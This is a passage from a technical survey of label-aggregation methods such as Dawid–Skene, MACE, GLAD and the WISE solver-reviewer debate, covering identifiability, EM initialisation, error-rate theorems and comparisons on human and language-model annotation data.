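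The third agent helps because its responses divide the items into subsets. The first two agents have the same error matrices in every subset, but the mix of true answers differs between subsets. Many pairs of error matrices could fit the first two agents' responses in any one subset, but under Kruskal's condition only one pair fits them in all the subsets.

Allman and colleagues apply the same theorem to larger panels by dividing the agents into three groups and treating each group's combined responses as the response of a single agent. For agents that can respond only yes or no, they show that 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 agents are enough for K possible true answers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Five agents are therefore enough for three possible true answers, which is one more agent than in Goodman's example, and seven agents are enough for five possible true answers.

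The guarantee for larger panels is "generic", meaning that its exceptions, such as agents that guess, make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible parameters. Real agents will almost never be exact exceptions, but they can be close to one, and the closer they are, the more items it takes to estimate their error matrices. Identifiability theorems don't give the number of items needed, because they assume exact frequencies, as if there were unlimited items.

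### Local maxima and spectral initialisation

Even when the true parameters are identifiable, EM may stop at a local maximum, depending on where it started. A common remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, but that solution can be degenerate. Rozza and colleagues tried 25 starting points for their panel of nine language models. When each model supplied a distribution over the possible answers, the default start always reached the best solution they found. When each model supplied a single answer, there was also a degenerate solution with a higher likelihood, which this method could have selected.

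Zhang and colleagues instead calculate a starting point directly from the data, using a spectral method (one based on eigenvalues and eigenvectors). They first assign the agents at random to three groups and average the responses within each group, so that the groups serve as Kruskal's three agents. They then tabulate how often each combination of responses occurs across the three groups. If the model is true, this table is a sum of K simple pieces, one for each true answer, and a procedure similar to finding eigenvectors separates them. Each piece gives the class prior of one true answer and the matching row of a group's average error matrix.

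The method recovers the components in no particular order, so it labels each one with its most probable response. This step requires the agents to be better than chance. Finally, the method estimates each agent's error matrix from how often its responses coincide with those of another group, and EM starts from these estimates.

For the one-coin model, the rates at which pairs of agents agree are enough. Define

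Nᵢⱼ = ((K − 1)/K) × (agreement rate of i and j − 1/K)

If the model is true, Nᵢⱼ equals (aᵢ − 1/K)(aⱼ − 1/K), so with three agents

a₁ = 1/K + √(N₁₂N₁₃/N₂₃)

In the earlier five-option example, the strong agent agreed with each weak agent on 37.5% of items, and the weak agents agreed with each other on 25%. The values of N are therefore 0.14, 0.14 and 0.04. The estimated accuracy is 0.2 + √(0.14 × 0.14 / 0.04) = 0.9 for the strong agent and 0.2 + √(0.14 × 0.04 / 0.14) = 0.4 for each weak agent, and both values are correct. Taking the positive square root means assuming that the agents are better than chance.

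Zhang and colleagues proved that a single cycle of EM from the spectral start labels every item correctly with high probability, given enough agents and items. For the full model, the number of items required grows with the fifth power of the number of options and the inverse 13th power of a quantity that measures how well the groups distinguish the options. If agents are right 80% of the time on two equally common options, the formula without its logarithms and unspecified constants gives about 20 trillion items for the full model and about 50,000 for the one-coin model.

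These numbers are sufficient for the proof, but far fewer items seem to be enough in practice. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 agents and 1,000 items with two options, where each agent labelled about a fifth of the items. EM mislabelled 7.64% of items from the spectral start and 7.65% from a majority-vote start, while majority voting alone mislabelled 18.85%. On five sets of human labels, the error rates from the two starts never differed by more than about one percentage point, and the majority-vote start was slightly better on two of them. The spectral start converged faster in the simulation, but its main advantage is the guarantee, and a majority-vote start is probably adequate for most panels. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) shows that, with two options, a different algorithm can match the best achievable error rate without EM.

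### Error rates when the agents' accuracies are known

Even with exact error matrices, some labels will be wrong, because several good agents sometimes err on the same item by chance. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, derived how quickly the error rate of the best possible rule falls as the number of agents, J, grows. For one-coin agents with two options, the error rate is roughly exp(−cJ), where c is the average of −ln(2√(a(1 − a))) over the agents and a is an agent's accuracy. An error rate of ε therefore requires about ln(1/ε)/c agents. For a 1% error rate, that is 9 agents with 90% accuracy, 21 with 80%, or 226 with 60%. The formula becomes exact only for large crowds and overestimates the number needed for small ones. By direct calculation, 13 agents with 80% accuracy are enough for a 1% error rate.

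The error rate of majority voting also falls exponentially, but more slowly unless all the agents are equally accurate. In a large crowd where half the agents are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, majority voting needs about 58% more agents than the best rule to reach the same error rate. It does much worse in a case that Gao and Zhou consider, where a few experts are always right and the other agents guess. With 100 experts among 10,000 agents, majority voting is wrong on about 16% of items, and with far fewer experts it is hardly better than guessing.

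*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) proves upper limits on the error rate that hold for any number of agents and items. For majority voting, the only condition is that the agents' average accuracy exceeds 1/K. With two options and nine agents whose accuracy averages 80%, the limit is 20%. If each agent is right exactly 80% of the time, the actual error rate is 2%, about a tenth of the limit.

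Li and Yu also found that their limit is lowest when each agent's voting weight is proportional to Ka − 1, where K is the number of options and a is the agent's accuracy. This is close to the log-odds weight for agents near chance. It gives accurate agents relatively less weight, because it has a maximum, while the log-odds weight grows indefinitely as accuracy approaches 100%. With two options, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets four times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time, instead of 5.4 times. This makes the vote less sensitive to an estimated accuracy that is too close to 100%.

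### Error rates when the accuracies are estimates

It is harder to prove anything once the accuracies come from the same responses as the labels. Li and Yu have a result for a simple procedure with two options. It takes a majority vote, measures how often each agent agrees with the result, and votes again using weights based on those rates. For J agents, the theorem requires an average accuracy of at least

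1/2 + 1/J + √((J − 1) ln 2 / (2J²))

With three or four agents this is more than 1, so the theorem cannot apply. Nine agents need an average of about 80%. Even if all nine are right 90% of the time and there are 1,000 items, the theorem only guarantees an error rate below 51%, whereas a plain majority vote by such agents would be wrong on about 0.1% of items. Li and Yu do not cover EM, which they describe as hard to analyse.

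Gao and Zhou come closer to a guarantee for EM. They consider one-coin agents with two options and keep each estimated accuracy a small distance from 0 and 1, which serves the same purpose as smoothing. They start EM from a point calculated from the responses. With high probability, the error rate after any number of cycles is then at most exp(−Jν/2), where ν is the average of (2a − 1)² over the agents. They prove that no method can improve on this type of bound by more than a constant factor in the exponent. If no agent's accuracy is too close to 0 or 1, ordinary EM gives the same results from the same start.

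However, the conditions of this theorem exclude small panels. One condition is that ν must be at least (ln I + ln J)/J for I items and J agents. With nine agents and 1,000 items the minimum is 1.01, but even perfect agents have a ν of 1. A crowd of 100 agents, each right 80% of the time, could meet the stated conditions with ten million items. The theorem also excludes questions whose two answers are equally common, because the starting estimate of an agent's accuracy is based on how often it gives each response. If half of the true answers are X, an agent responds X half the time whatever its accuracy.

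These theorems show that the method is sound for large crowds, but none of them gives a useful error rate for EM on a typical panel of language models, with three to nine agents and perhaps a thousand items.

### The assumptions and where the theorems use them

The theorems rest on five assumptions:

1. **Conditional independence.** Every theorem in this section uses it. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that when it fails, a rule that relies on it can keep making avoidable errors however many judges one adds.

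2. **One error matrix per agent for all items.** Every theorem uses this too, in some cases with the simpler one-coin matrix. Gao and Zhou show what can happen otherwise. In their example, half of the agents are right 80% of the time on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, and the other half do the reverse. EM learns the weights mainly from the common items, so it trusts agents that guess on the rare ones. With a probability of at least 30%, the resulting errors amount to an eighth or more of the number of rare items, even in a large crowd. Majority voting, which gives the specialists in each type an equal say, has an error rate that falls exponentially as the crowd grows. The same thing could happen to a panel in which some models are good at mathematics and others at law, if nearly all the questions are about one subject.

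3. **A shared label set.** The voting theorems and the spectral method need all the agents to choose from the same K options. Kruskal's theorem does not, and allows each agent its own set of responses.

4. **One true answer per item.** All the theorems assume this. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that there may be no objective answer when people judge art or the sentiment of a text, and sometimes even in medical diagnosis. The model is also wrong if the agents are rating a quality that varies continuously, a case that *AGORA* (2026) analyses.

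5. **Enough items.** The identifiability theorems assume unlimited items, while Zhang and colleagues and Gao and Zhou state how the required number depends on the agents. The results for majority voting and for known accuracies need no minimum, since there is nothing to estimate.

Walter and Irwig's test of fit can detect a violation of these assumptions if there are enough agents to give more independent response frequencies than parameters. It does not identify which assumption failed, and some may be false even when the model fits well. The theorems also don't establish whether a panel of language models meets the assumptions.

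## MACE and other models, tested on human annotators

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a compromise between the full error matrix and the one-coin model. A full error matrix can describe almost any pattern of mistakes, but estimating it takes many items. The one-coin model needs far fewer items but cannot describe an agent that overuses one response. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed MACE for paid online workers, some of whom click through a task without reading it. These spammers may choose the first option every time or pick at random.

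### How MACE works

MACE assumes that agent j reports the true answer to an item with probability tⱼ, and otherwise ignores the item and draws a response from a habit distribution hⱼ, which is the same for every item. A response drawn this way can be right only by chance. Hovy and colleagues concede that real workers sometimes err even when they try, but they accepted the simplification because a model with too many parameters can fit coincidences in the data.

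These assumptions fix the form of the error matrix:

θⱼ(k, k) = tⱼ + (1 − tⱼ)hⱼ(k)

θⱼ(k, l) = (1 − tⱼ)hⱼ(l) for every wrong response l

The matrix is tⱼ times the identity matrix plus (1 − tⱼ) times a matrix whose rows all equal hⱼ. Suppose that an agent reports the true answer half the time, and that its habit is to choose A with probability 60% and each of the other four options with probability 10%. Its error matrix is then:

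| True answer | Responds A | Responds B | Responds C | Responds D | Responds E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Within each column, the off-diagonal entries are equal. An agent in this model can overuse A, but it must be equally likely to answer A when the truth is B and when the truth is C.

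The restriction saves many parameters:

| Model | Parameters per agent, K options | With five options | Nine agents, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dawid–Skene | K(K − 1) | 20 | 180 |
| MACE | K | 5 | 45 |
| One-coin | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The one-coin model is the special case of MACE in which an agent that guesses picks each of the K options with equal probability. If t is the probability that the agent doesn't guess, its accuracy is t + (1 − t)/K. An agent that is right on 40% of five-option questions therefore has a t of 0.25.

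With two options, MACE and the full model both have two parameters per agent, and t equals the sum of the agent's accuracies on the two true answers, minus one. Passonneau and Carpenter's first annotator, who is right 75% of the time on sense 1 and 60% on sense 2, has a t of 0.35 and a habit of choosing sense 1 about 62% of the time. Because t cannot be negative, MACE can at best ignore an agent that is always wrong on yes-or-no questions, while the full model can use that agent's answers. The same limit rules out label switching, because swapping the two rows of a better-than-chance agent would make t negative.

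Under MACE, a response of l multiplies the odds of l against every other option by

1 + tⱼ / ((1 − tⱼ)hⱼ(l))

The less often an agent gives a response out of habit, the more that response counts. For the agent in the example, a response of A multiplies the odds of A by 2.7, while a response of C multiplies the odds of C by 11. If two such agents answer A and a third answers C, the most probable answer is C, at 52% against 34% for A. The one-coin model would choose the majority answer, A, if the three agents were equally accurate.

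EM for MACE uses the usual E-step, with the restricted matrices, and adds one calculation. If agent j responded l to item i, the probability that it was reporting the true answer rather than following its habit is

qᵢ(l) × tⱼ / (tⱼ + (1 − tⱼ)hⱼ(l))

The M-step sets tⱼ to the average of these probabilities over all the agent's responses. It then estimates the agent's habit from the same responses, weighting each by the probability that it came from habit. In the example, the agent's response of A counts as only 0.63 of a genuine report even when A is certainly the true answer, compared with 0.91 for a response of C when C is certainly true.

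MACE assumes that every option is equally likely to be the true answer, rather than estimating class priors. In Passonneau and Carpenter's example, this assumption would raise the probability of sense 1 from 11% to 34%. If one answer is correct much more often than the others, MACE may attribute its frequency to annotators' habits and give that response less weight, even though the frequency is a reason to give it more.

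Hovy and colleagues ran EM from 100 random starting points and kept the solution with the highest likelihood. They also tried variational Bayes, which estimates a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single value and lets the user state prior beliefs. Their prior for t puts 41% of its probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, reflecting a belief that workers tend to try either on nearly every item or on hardly any. Their prior for the habit has the same effect as adding about ten imaginary responses per option. If an agent has few habitual responses, its estimated habit is therefore spread almost evenly across the options, and MACE behaves much like the one-coin model.

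### GLAD, Wawa, Zero-Based Skill and M-MSR

GLAD, a model from 2009, also accounts for each item's difficulty. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the log-odds that an agent is right under GLAD as the agent's ability multiplied by the item's easiness, which is always positive. An agent with an ability of 2.2 is right 90% of the time on items with an easiness of 1, but 61% on items with an easiness of 0.2.

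With two equally common options, the easiness of an item multiplies every agent's weight by the same factor. It therefore changes the probability the model gives to the winning answer, but it can change which answer wins only by affecting the estimates of ability. With more options, easiness can change the winner directly. In the five-option example, one agent with 90% accuracy exactly balanced two with 60%. If those figures apply to items with an easiness of 1, the pair should win on harder items and the strong agent on easier ones.

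GLAD usefully relaxes conditional independence by allowing agents to all do badly on the same hard items. But it gives any agent with positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right on every item, so it cannot represent a trick question that fools most of the good agents. It also has a parameter for every item, which must be estimated from just nine responses when the panel has nine agents.

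Wawa, short for Worker Agreement with Aggregate, is much simpler. It is a version of the two-vote procedure that Li and Yu analysed, and it weights each agent's second vote by how often that agent agreed with the majority. In the ten-question example, A, B and C agreed with the majority on ten, nine and seven questions, so their weights are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. On the eleventh question, B and C outvote A by 1.6 to 1.0, whereas EM slightly favoured A's answer. Wawa's weights are usually too similar, since even an agent that guesses between two options gets a weight of about one half instead of zero.

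Zero-Based Skill repeats this idea in small steps, moving each agent's weight towards its current rate of agreement with the weighted vote. Its developers told He, Huang and colleagues (*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, 2024) that they built it for labels that arrive in a continuous stream, where refitting a model to all the data each time would be slow.

M-MSR (Matrix Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or MMSR) estimates each agent's skill from how often each pair of agents agrees. Under the one-coin model, these agreement rates depend on a single skill per agent. M-MSR searches for the skills that reproduce all the pairwise rates and discards the most extreme values at each step, so that a few hostile agents cannot distort the other estimates. He et al. report that the program sometimes failed with fewer than ten workers, which would be a problem for most panels of language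 models.

### The first tests of MACE

Hovy and colleagues used three sets of labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Ten workers labelled each item, and experts had supplied the correct answers. In the largest set, RTE, 164 workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 800 pairs. MACE was right on 93% of the pairs and majority voting on 90%. On 462 questions about the order of two events, MACE scored 94% and majority voting 93%. On 177 questions about word senses, both methods scored 99%, since almost all the workers were nearly always right.

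These gains are small, and two more elaborate models had already reached about the same accuracy on these data. MACE was more useful for identifying good workers. With variational Bayes, the correlation between a worker's estimated t and true accuracy was at least 0.90 on all three datasets, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for the worker's average agreement with other workers. With ordinary EM, the correlation was 0.87 and 0.88 on the two larger datasets but only 0.44 on the word senses, where the workers differed little.

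The posteriors also helped identify which labels to trust. For MACE with variational Bayes, keeping only the three quarters of items with the most certain posteriors raised accuracy to 98% on both of the larger sets.

To test MACE on worse crowds, Hovy and colleagues simulated 20 annotators and 100 items, with ten responses per item and either two or four options. Between zero and ten annotators were good, meaning they were right 95% of the time. The rest guessed at random or always chose the first option. With eight good annotators and twelve who always choose the first of four options, a typical item gets about four good responses and six first-option responses, so majority voting is usually right only when the first option is correct. MACE can attribute the constant responses entirely to habit, so that they don't affect its estimate of the correct answer.

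In these simulations, MACE needed fewer good annotators than majority voting to reach high accuracy. Random guessers were generally easier to handle than annotators who always chose the first option, perhaps because annotators of the second kind agree with one another. When most annotators were bad, variational Bayes did worse than EM because its priors no longer matched the annotators. The simulated spammers behaved exactly as MACE assumes, so the results show that the estimation works but not that real annotators fit the model.

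### Six models compared

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models on the same three datasets and on a much larger one from Phrase Detectives, an online game. This larger dataset contains 43,161 labels from 294 players, who classified 5,892 phrases as introducing something new, referring to something already mentioned, stating a property or referring to nothing.

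Two of the models ignored differences between annotators. One gave every annotator the same error matrix, and the other modelled only item difficulty. Both scored 89% on RTE, below the 90% of a majority vote, while Dawid–Skene scored 92% and MACE 93%. On the two smaller sets, all the models performed about equally well.

On Phrase Detectives, Dawid–Skene was right on 94% of phrases, MACE on 93% and majority voting on 88%. The gaps were larger in the macro-averaged F-measure, which combines precision and recall and counts rare classes as heavily as common ones. Dawid–Skene scored 0.87, MACE 0.83 and majority voting 0.73. Dawid–Skene's full confusion matrices seem to have helped mainly with the rare classes.

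One good player's results show why. The full model estimated that this player called 21% of the "property" phrases new, but only 6% or 7% of the phrases in each of the other two classes. The player confused property phrases with new ones because phrases such as "a policeman" are common in both classes. MACE gave the same player a t of 0.92 and a 52% chance of answering "new" when guessing. These values imply that the player would call only 4% of property phrases new, the same as for every other class, so MACE missed the one mistake that the player made often.

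Both models identified a player who had confessed to spamming. The player's full matrix had nearly identical rows, with at least 92% of responses "new" whatever the true answer, and MACE estimated a t of zero. Accuracy alone is a poor test for spamming, since half of the confessed spammers were right at least 55% of the time because "new" is the most common class.

Paun and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted unseen labels. On the 177 word-sense items, the full model scored worst of the six models, which suggests that it had overfitted, while MACE did considerably better. On Phrase Detectives, the full model predicted better than MACE. A hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene, which pulls each annotator's matrix towards the group average, predicted better than the ordinary one on the two sets where overfitting was worst. But the hierarchical version labelled only 89% of phrases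 correctly on Phrase Detectives, probably because a few experts and many weak players do not form a single group.

Paun and colleagues gave each row of the full matrix a flat prior, which does not favour correct responses. Felt, Ringger and colleagues (2015), in *Early Gains Matter*, cite an argument that flat priors can lead to degenerate results, so they give the diagonal extra weight. A better prior might have helped the full model on small data sets. Paun and colleagues also used a few expert labels per class to undo label switching, so their procedure was not fully unsupervised.

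### Later comparisons

The amount of data per annotator explains much of the variation in later results. Wullschleger and colleagues compared the methods on six data sets. The scores for five of them are below. They are F1 scores, averaged over the classes in proportion to their frequency, and for most purposes can be read like accuracies:

| Data set | Labels per annotator | Dawid–Skene parameters per annotator | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE | GLAD |
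|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals | 2,603 | 210 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Music genres | 67 | 90 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Film reviews | 137 | 2 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| RTE | 34 | 2 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| Small photographs | 201 | 90 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.2 |

Dawid–Skene led most clearly on the animal photographs, where particular species look alike and each annotator supplied about 12 labels per parameter. On the music clips, it had fewer labels than parameters and scored lower than MACE, though the difference could be due to chance. On the small photographs, which had only three labels per picture, it did slightly worse than a majority vote. All the methods scored about 99% on the sixth set, which had around 51 labels per picture.

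The RTE row shows why small differences deserve little weight. Dawid–Skene was 0.7 points ahead of MACE there, while Paun and colleagues found MACE ahead by one point, or eight of the 800 items, on the same collection of labels.

*Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit* (Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin, 2021) found no overall winner either. On labels for document relevance, Dawid–Skene was right 61.5% of the time, majority voting 53.6%, MACE 50.1% and M-MSR 42.5%. On ratings of adult content, Wawa was the best, at 76.6%, and Dawid–Skene was the worst, at 74.8%.

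He and colleagues collected a much noisier set. They asked 415 Mechanical Turk workers to label 3,177 pieces of scientific abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. Each piece got 20 labels through each of two versions of the web page, 127,080 in total, and a biomedical expert provided the answer key. Most workers were right only 20% to 30% of the time, which is close to guessing among five options. The table gives the accuracies for the more elaborate web page, first with all the workers and then without anyone whom the researchers had removed for poor work:

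| Method | All workers | After removals |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.2% | 49.0% |
| Full Dawid–Skene | 55.5% | 63.7% |
| One-coin Dawid–Skene | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| MACE | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| GLAD | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| Zero-Based Skill | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Wawa | 47.0% | 54.5% |
| M-MSR | 42.8% | 46.7% |

MACE was the only method that did well without the removals, which is unsurprising with so many workers near chance. The one-coin model gained 30 points once the worst workers were removed. It probably could not handle workers who overused one label, since it has no parameter for this. The removals relied partly on one researcher's hand-made labels, so the one-coin model's 81.5% did not come only from agreement among workers.

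The full model had trouble with the rare label "other". After the removals, only about 5% of the pieces it labelled "other" belonged there. When a class has almost no items, there is little data to estimate its row of the error matrix, and EM can end up using that class for something else. MACE was also the best method on the simpler web page, but it reached only 67.5% there, with or without the removal of workers. The one-coin model was close behind, at 66.3% with all the workers and 67.1% after the removals.

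### When dissent looks like spam

MACE rates an agent by how often its responses follow the inferred true answer. On questions of opinion, someone with unusual views can therefore look the same as someone who is not paying attention.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this on two sets of responses in which other checks had already identified the spammers. In the first, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated 350 chatbot conversations for harmful content. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their experience of the work. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the respondents by MACE's estimate of t and by two measures based on agreement, then removed the lowest-ranked.

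A filter that removes nobody classifies 85% of the first group and 81% of the second correctly, because most people are honest. On the harm ratings, MACE beat this only when it removed few people, and did best when it removed about 2% to 4%. On the survey, it never beat removing nobody. Removing more people excluded honest respondents who disagreed with the rest and moved the average ratings away from those of the honest group.

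Most spammers' responses resembled everyone else's, and those that stood out were unusually repetitive rather than unusually random. Fleisig and colleagues also replaced the real spammers with simulated ones who always gave the most common answer. In the harm ratings, MACE identified these spammers perfectly, while the agreement measures did badly because a constant common answer agrees with many people. In the survey, MACE failed too, because honest answers clustered around the same value, which made the spammers seem competent.

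A panel of language models that rates harm or quality could have the same problem. A model with a defensible minority view would lose influence on every item, including those it rates correctly.

### Choosing a model for multiple-choice questions

Most tests of language models use questions with lettered options. Option A may be a date in one question and a chemical in another, so A and C have no fixed meanings that could make them easy to confuse across the whole test. If the order of the options is random, a full error matrix can therefore record only an agent's accuracy and any preference it has for certain positions. The confusion between "new" and "property" in Phrase Detectives was different, because each label kept the same meaning for every phrase.

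MACE has five parameters for each agent, enough to describe one accuracy and a preference among five positions. The other 15 parameters of a full matrix mostly fit noise. Suppose a test has 500 questions, with 100 correct answers under each letter, and an agent is right 80% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly. Each entry for a wrong answer in its matrix should then be 0.05, and a response of A should multiply the odds of A over C by 16.

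Even if we knew the true answers, the full model would estimate each of these entries from 100 items, with a standard error of about 0.02. An estimate of 0.03 would raise the multiplier to 27, and one of 0.07 would lower it to 11. MACE pools the mistakes in each column, which reduces the standard error to about 0.01. The one-coin model pools all the mistakes and reduces it to less than 0.005.

MACE's equal class priors also suit such a test if the test writer spread the correct answers evenly among the letters. Estimating the priors would then add four parameters with no benefit.

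The choice between MACE and the one-coin model depends on whether the agents have position habits, which is easy to check without an answer key. If the correct answers are evenly distributed across five letters, an agent without a habit gives each letter about 20% of the time, while the agent in the MACE example would answer A on 40% of the questions.

Habits do the most harm when agents share them. Suppose two agents each know half the answers and respond A whenever they do not know. On questions whose answer is not A, they both wrongly respond A 25% of the time. Under a one-coin model with the same overall accuracy of 60%, they would make the same mistake on only 4% of questions, so the model would count much of their agreement as evidence of skill, whereas MACE can attribute it to habit.

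A program can also remove the habit from the data by shuffling the options separately for each agent and recording the content of the chosen option instead of its letter. A preference for the first position then falls on a random option each time. In that case the one-coin model is probably the best choice, and it also works when the number of options varies.

None of these models can represent a wrong option that is tempting for a reason specific to the question. A common misconception may lead several agents to choose option B on one question and option D on another. An error matrix averages over questions, so it cannot capture this pattern however many parameters it has. GLAD can assign a lower probability to its answer on such a question, but it still assumes that capable agents are more likely than not to be right.

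### From human annotators to language models

Panels of language models usually have fewer annotators than human crowds, but each annotator labels more items. In RTE, 164 people labelled a median of 20 items each, while all nine models in Kohli's panel labelled all 1,000 items. With 50 times as many labels per agent, a full error matrix is less likely to overfit than it was on the smaller human data sets. But because a panel has few members, a single badly estimated weight can affect every item.

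The main source of improvement may also be different for language models. On the noisiest human data, the best methods gained most of their advantage by discounting people who were hardly better than chance. A language model can be weak at a subject or prefer certain positions, but it probably seldom ignores a question to save time. If all the agents on a panel seriously try to answer and are similarly accurate, MACE has much less to correct, and its prior, that agents either try or do not, describes them poorly.

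The tests on people also provide little information about shared mistakes, because crowd workers usually label items separately and have different backgrounds. All the models compared here, except those with item difficulty, assume that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. Good results with people do not establish that this assumption is harmless for language models.

He and colleagues included one language model in their crowd. GPT-4 alone was right on 83.6% of the pieces. When they added its labels to those of the remaining workers on the more elaborate web page, the one-coin model reached 87.5% and MACE 87.0%, while full Dawid–Skene reached 78.2% and a majority vote 58.3%. The workers helped mainly with the "finding" category, the only one in which the best aggregates of their labels matched or beat GPT-4. On the simpler web page, no method did better than GPT-4 alone.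 The experiment suggests that these methods can combine a strong model with weaker sources that make different mistakes. Because it included only one language model, it could not test what happens when several make the same mistake.

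## Extending the model to solvers and reviewers

Whether a reviewer should approve a solver's answer depends on what the answer is, and none of the models so far can represent this. Cherian and colleagues extended Dawid–Skene to cover both solvers and reviewers as part of WISE (Weighted Iterative Society-of-Experts), a procedure for running a debate and choosing the final answer.

### How a WISE debate runs

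Each solver receives a list of options and the problem, which may include a picture. Its instructions are to describe the picture in enough detail for a model that cannot see it, then solve the problem step by step and choose an option. The description is useful because some reviewers can only read text.

Each reviewer then receives the problem and a solver's response, with instructions to check whether the reasoning is consistent and the final answer is correct, without solving the problem itself. It writes comments and then gives a mark of 2 if it judges the answer correct, 0 if it judges it wrong and 1 if it cannot tell. If a reviewer fails, the program records −1 and ignores its comments. Every reviewer marks every solver, so three solvers and three reviewers produce nine marks per round.

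Another language model, the orchestrator, summarises the comments on each solver's response and adds questions for the solver, for example about a part of the picture that the solver may have overlooked. The solver then answers again, using this feedback and its previous response. The debate ends when all the solvers agree and all the reviewers accept their answer, or after eight rounds. With three solvers and three reviewers, a problem takes about two rounds and 30 calls to language models on average.

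The same model can be both a solver and a reviewer. In one of the main configurations, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemma 3 all play both roles, so three of the nine marks in each round are a model's verdict on its own answer.

### A likelihood with two hidden variables

After the debate, WISE aggregates the answers and marks using a likelihood for each round. Ordinary Dawid–Skene has one hidden variable per problem, the true answer. WISE adds a second, the "true mark", which can be 0, 1 or 2. The solvers' answers depend on the true answer, and the reviewers' marks depend on the true mark.

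Let yᵢₛ be solver s's answer to problem i, and vᵢₛᵣ the mark that reviewer r gave to that answer. As before, πₖ is the class prior of option k, and θₛ is solver s's error matrix. Let ρₐ be the prior probability that the true mark is a, and let φᵣ(a, v) be the probability that reviewer r gives the mark v when the true mark is a. In this notation the likelihood is

L = ∏ᵢ Σₐ Σₖ ρₐ πₖ ∏ₛ θₛ(k, yᵢₛ) ∏ᵣ ∏ₛ φᵣ(a, vᵢₛᵣ)

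The prior factorises, so the probability of a true mark a together with a true answer k is ρₐπₖ. With five options and three marks, the double sum has 15 terms for each problem.

EM works much as it does for the ordinary model. The E-step computes the joint posterior of the true mark and the true answer:

γᵢ(a, k) = ρₐ πₖ ∏ₛ θₛ(k, yᵢₛ) ∏ᵣ ∏ₛ φᵣ(a, vᵢₛᵣ) / (the sum of the same expression over all marks and options)

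Adding up over the marks gives the posterior of each answer, qᵢ(k) = Σₐ γᵢ(a, k). Adding up over the answers gives the posterior of each mark, gᵢ(a) = Σₖ γᵢ(a, k). The M-step updates the class priors and the solvers' error matrices from qᵢ(k) exactly as in the ordinary model, and treats the marks in the same way:

- ρₐ = (1/I) Σᵢ gᵢ(a), where I is the number of problems
- φᵣ(a, v) = [Σ gᵢ(a) over the marks of v that reviewer r gave] / [Σ gᵢ(a) over all the marks reviewer r gave]

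When EM has converged, the program takes the most probable answer and the most probable mark for each problem.

### The final score

In the final step, Cherian and colleagues use the EM results to update the answers and marks, then add up the marks each answer received across all rounds. In a debate of k rounds, they multiply the marks from round l by l/(k(k+1)), so later rounds count for more. They choose the answer with the highest total.

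The divisor keeps the scores within a fixed range. The numbers from 1 to k add up to k(k+1)/2, so if a solver gives the same answer in every round and a reviewer marks it 2 each time, that solver and reviewer together add 1 to the answer's score. In a three-round debate, the multipliers are 1/12, 2/12 and 3/12. If a solver answers C, D and D, and a reviewer marks these answers 2, 1 and 2, then C gets 2/12 and D gets 2/12 + 6/12 = 8/12.

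Early rounds still have a lot of influence. Suppose a solver answers C in the first three rounds of a four-round debate, then changes to D, and all its answers get the same marks. C receives 60% of that solver's total score and D only 40%, even if the change corrected a mistake.

A mark of 0 leaves an answer's score unchanged. A mark of 1 adds half as much as a mark of 2, so an answer that three solvers share and that gets only 1s outscores an answer that one solver gives and that gets only 2s.

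### Why the likelihood splits in two

In the WISE likelihood, one group of factors depends only on the true answer k and the other only on the true mark a. A double sum of this kind is a product of two separate sums, just as xu + xv + yu + yv equals (x + y)(u + v). The likelihood is therefore

L = ∏ᵢ [Σₖ πₖ ∏ₛ θₛ(k, yᵢₛ)] × [Σₐ ρₐ ∏ᵣ ∏ₛ φᵣ(a, vᵢₛᵣ)]

The first bracket is the ordinary Dawid–Skene likelihood for the solvers' answers, and the second is the same kind for the reviewers' marks. The two share no parameters. Cherian and colleagues describe the formula as a "product of two mixtures of multinomial distributions", although they present the estimation as joint.

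The posterior splits in the same way. The second bracket cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of qᵢ(k), leaving the ordinary Dawid–Skene posterior, which contains no marks. The M-step for the solvers uses only qᵢ(k), so the marks do not affect the solvers' error matrices either. The printed EM algorithm is therefore two separate Dawid–Skene fits. A program could use the marks to choose the starting point, which might lead EM to a different local maximum, but after that they do not affect the posterior of the answers.

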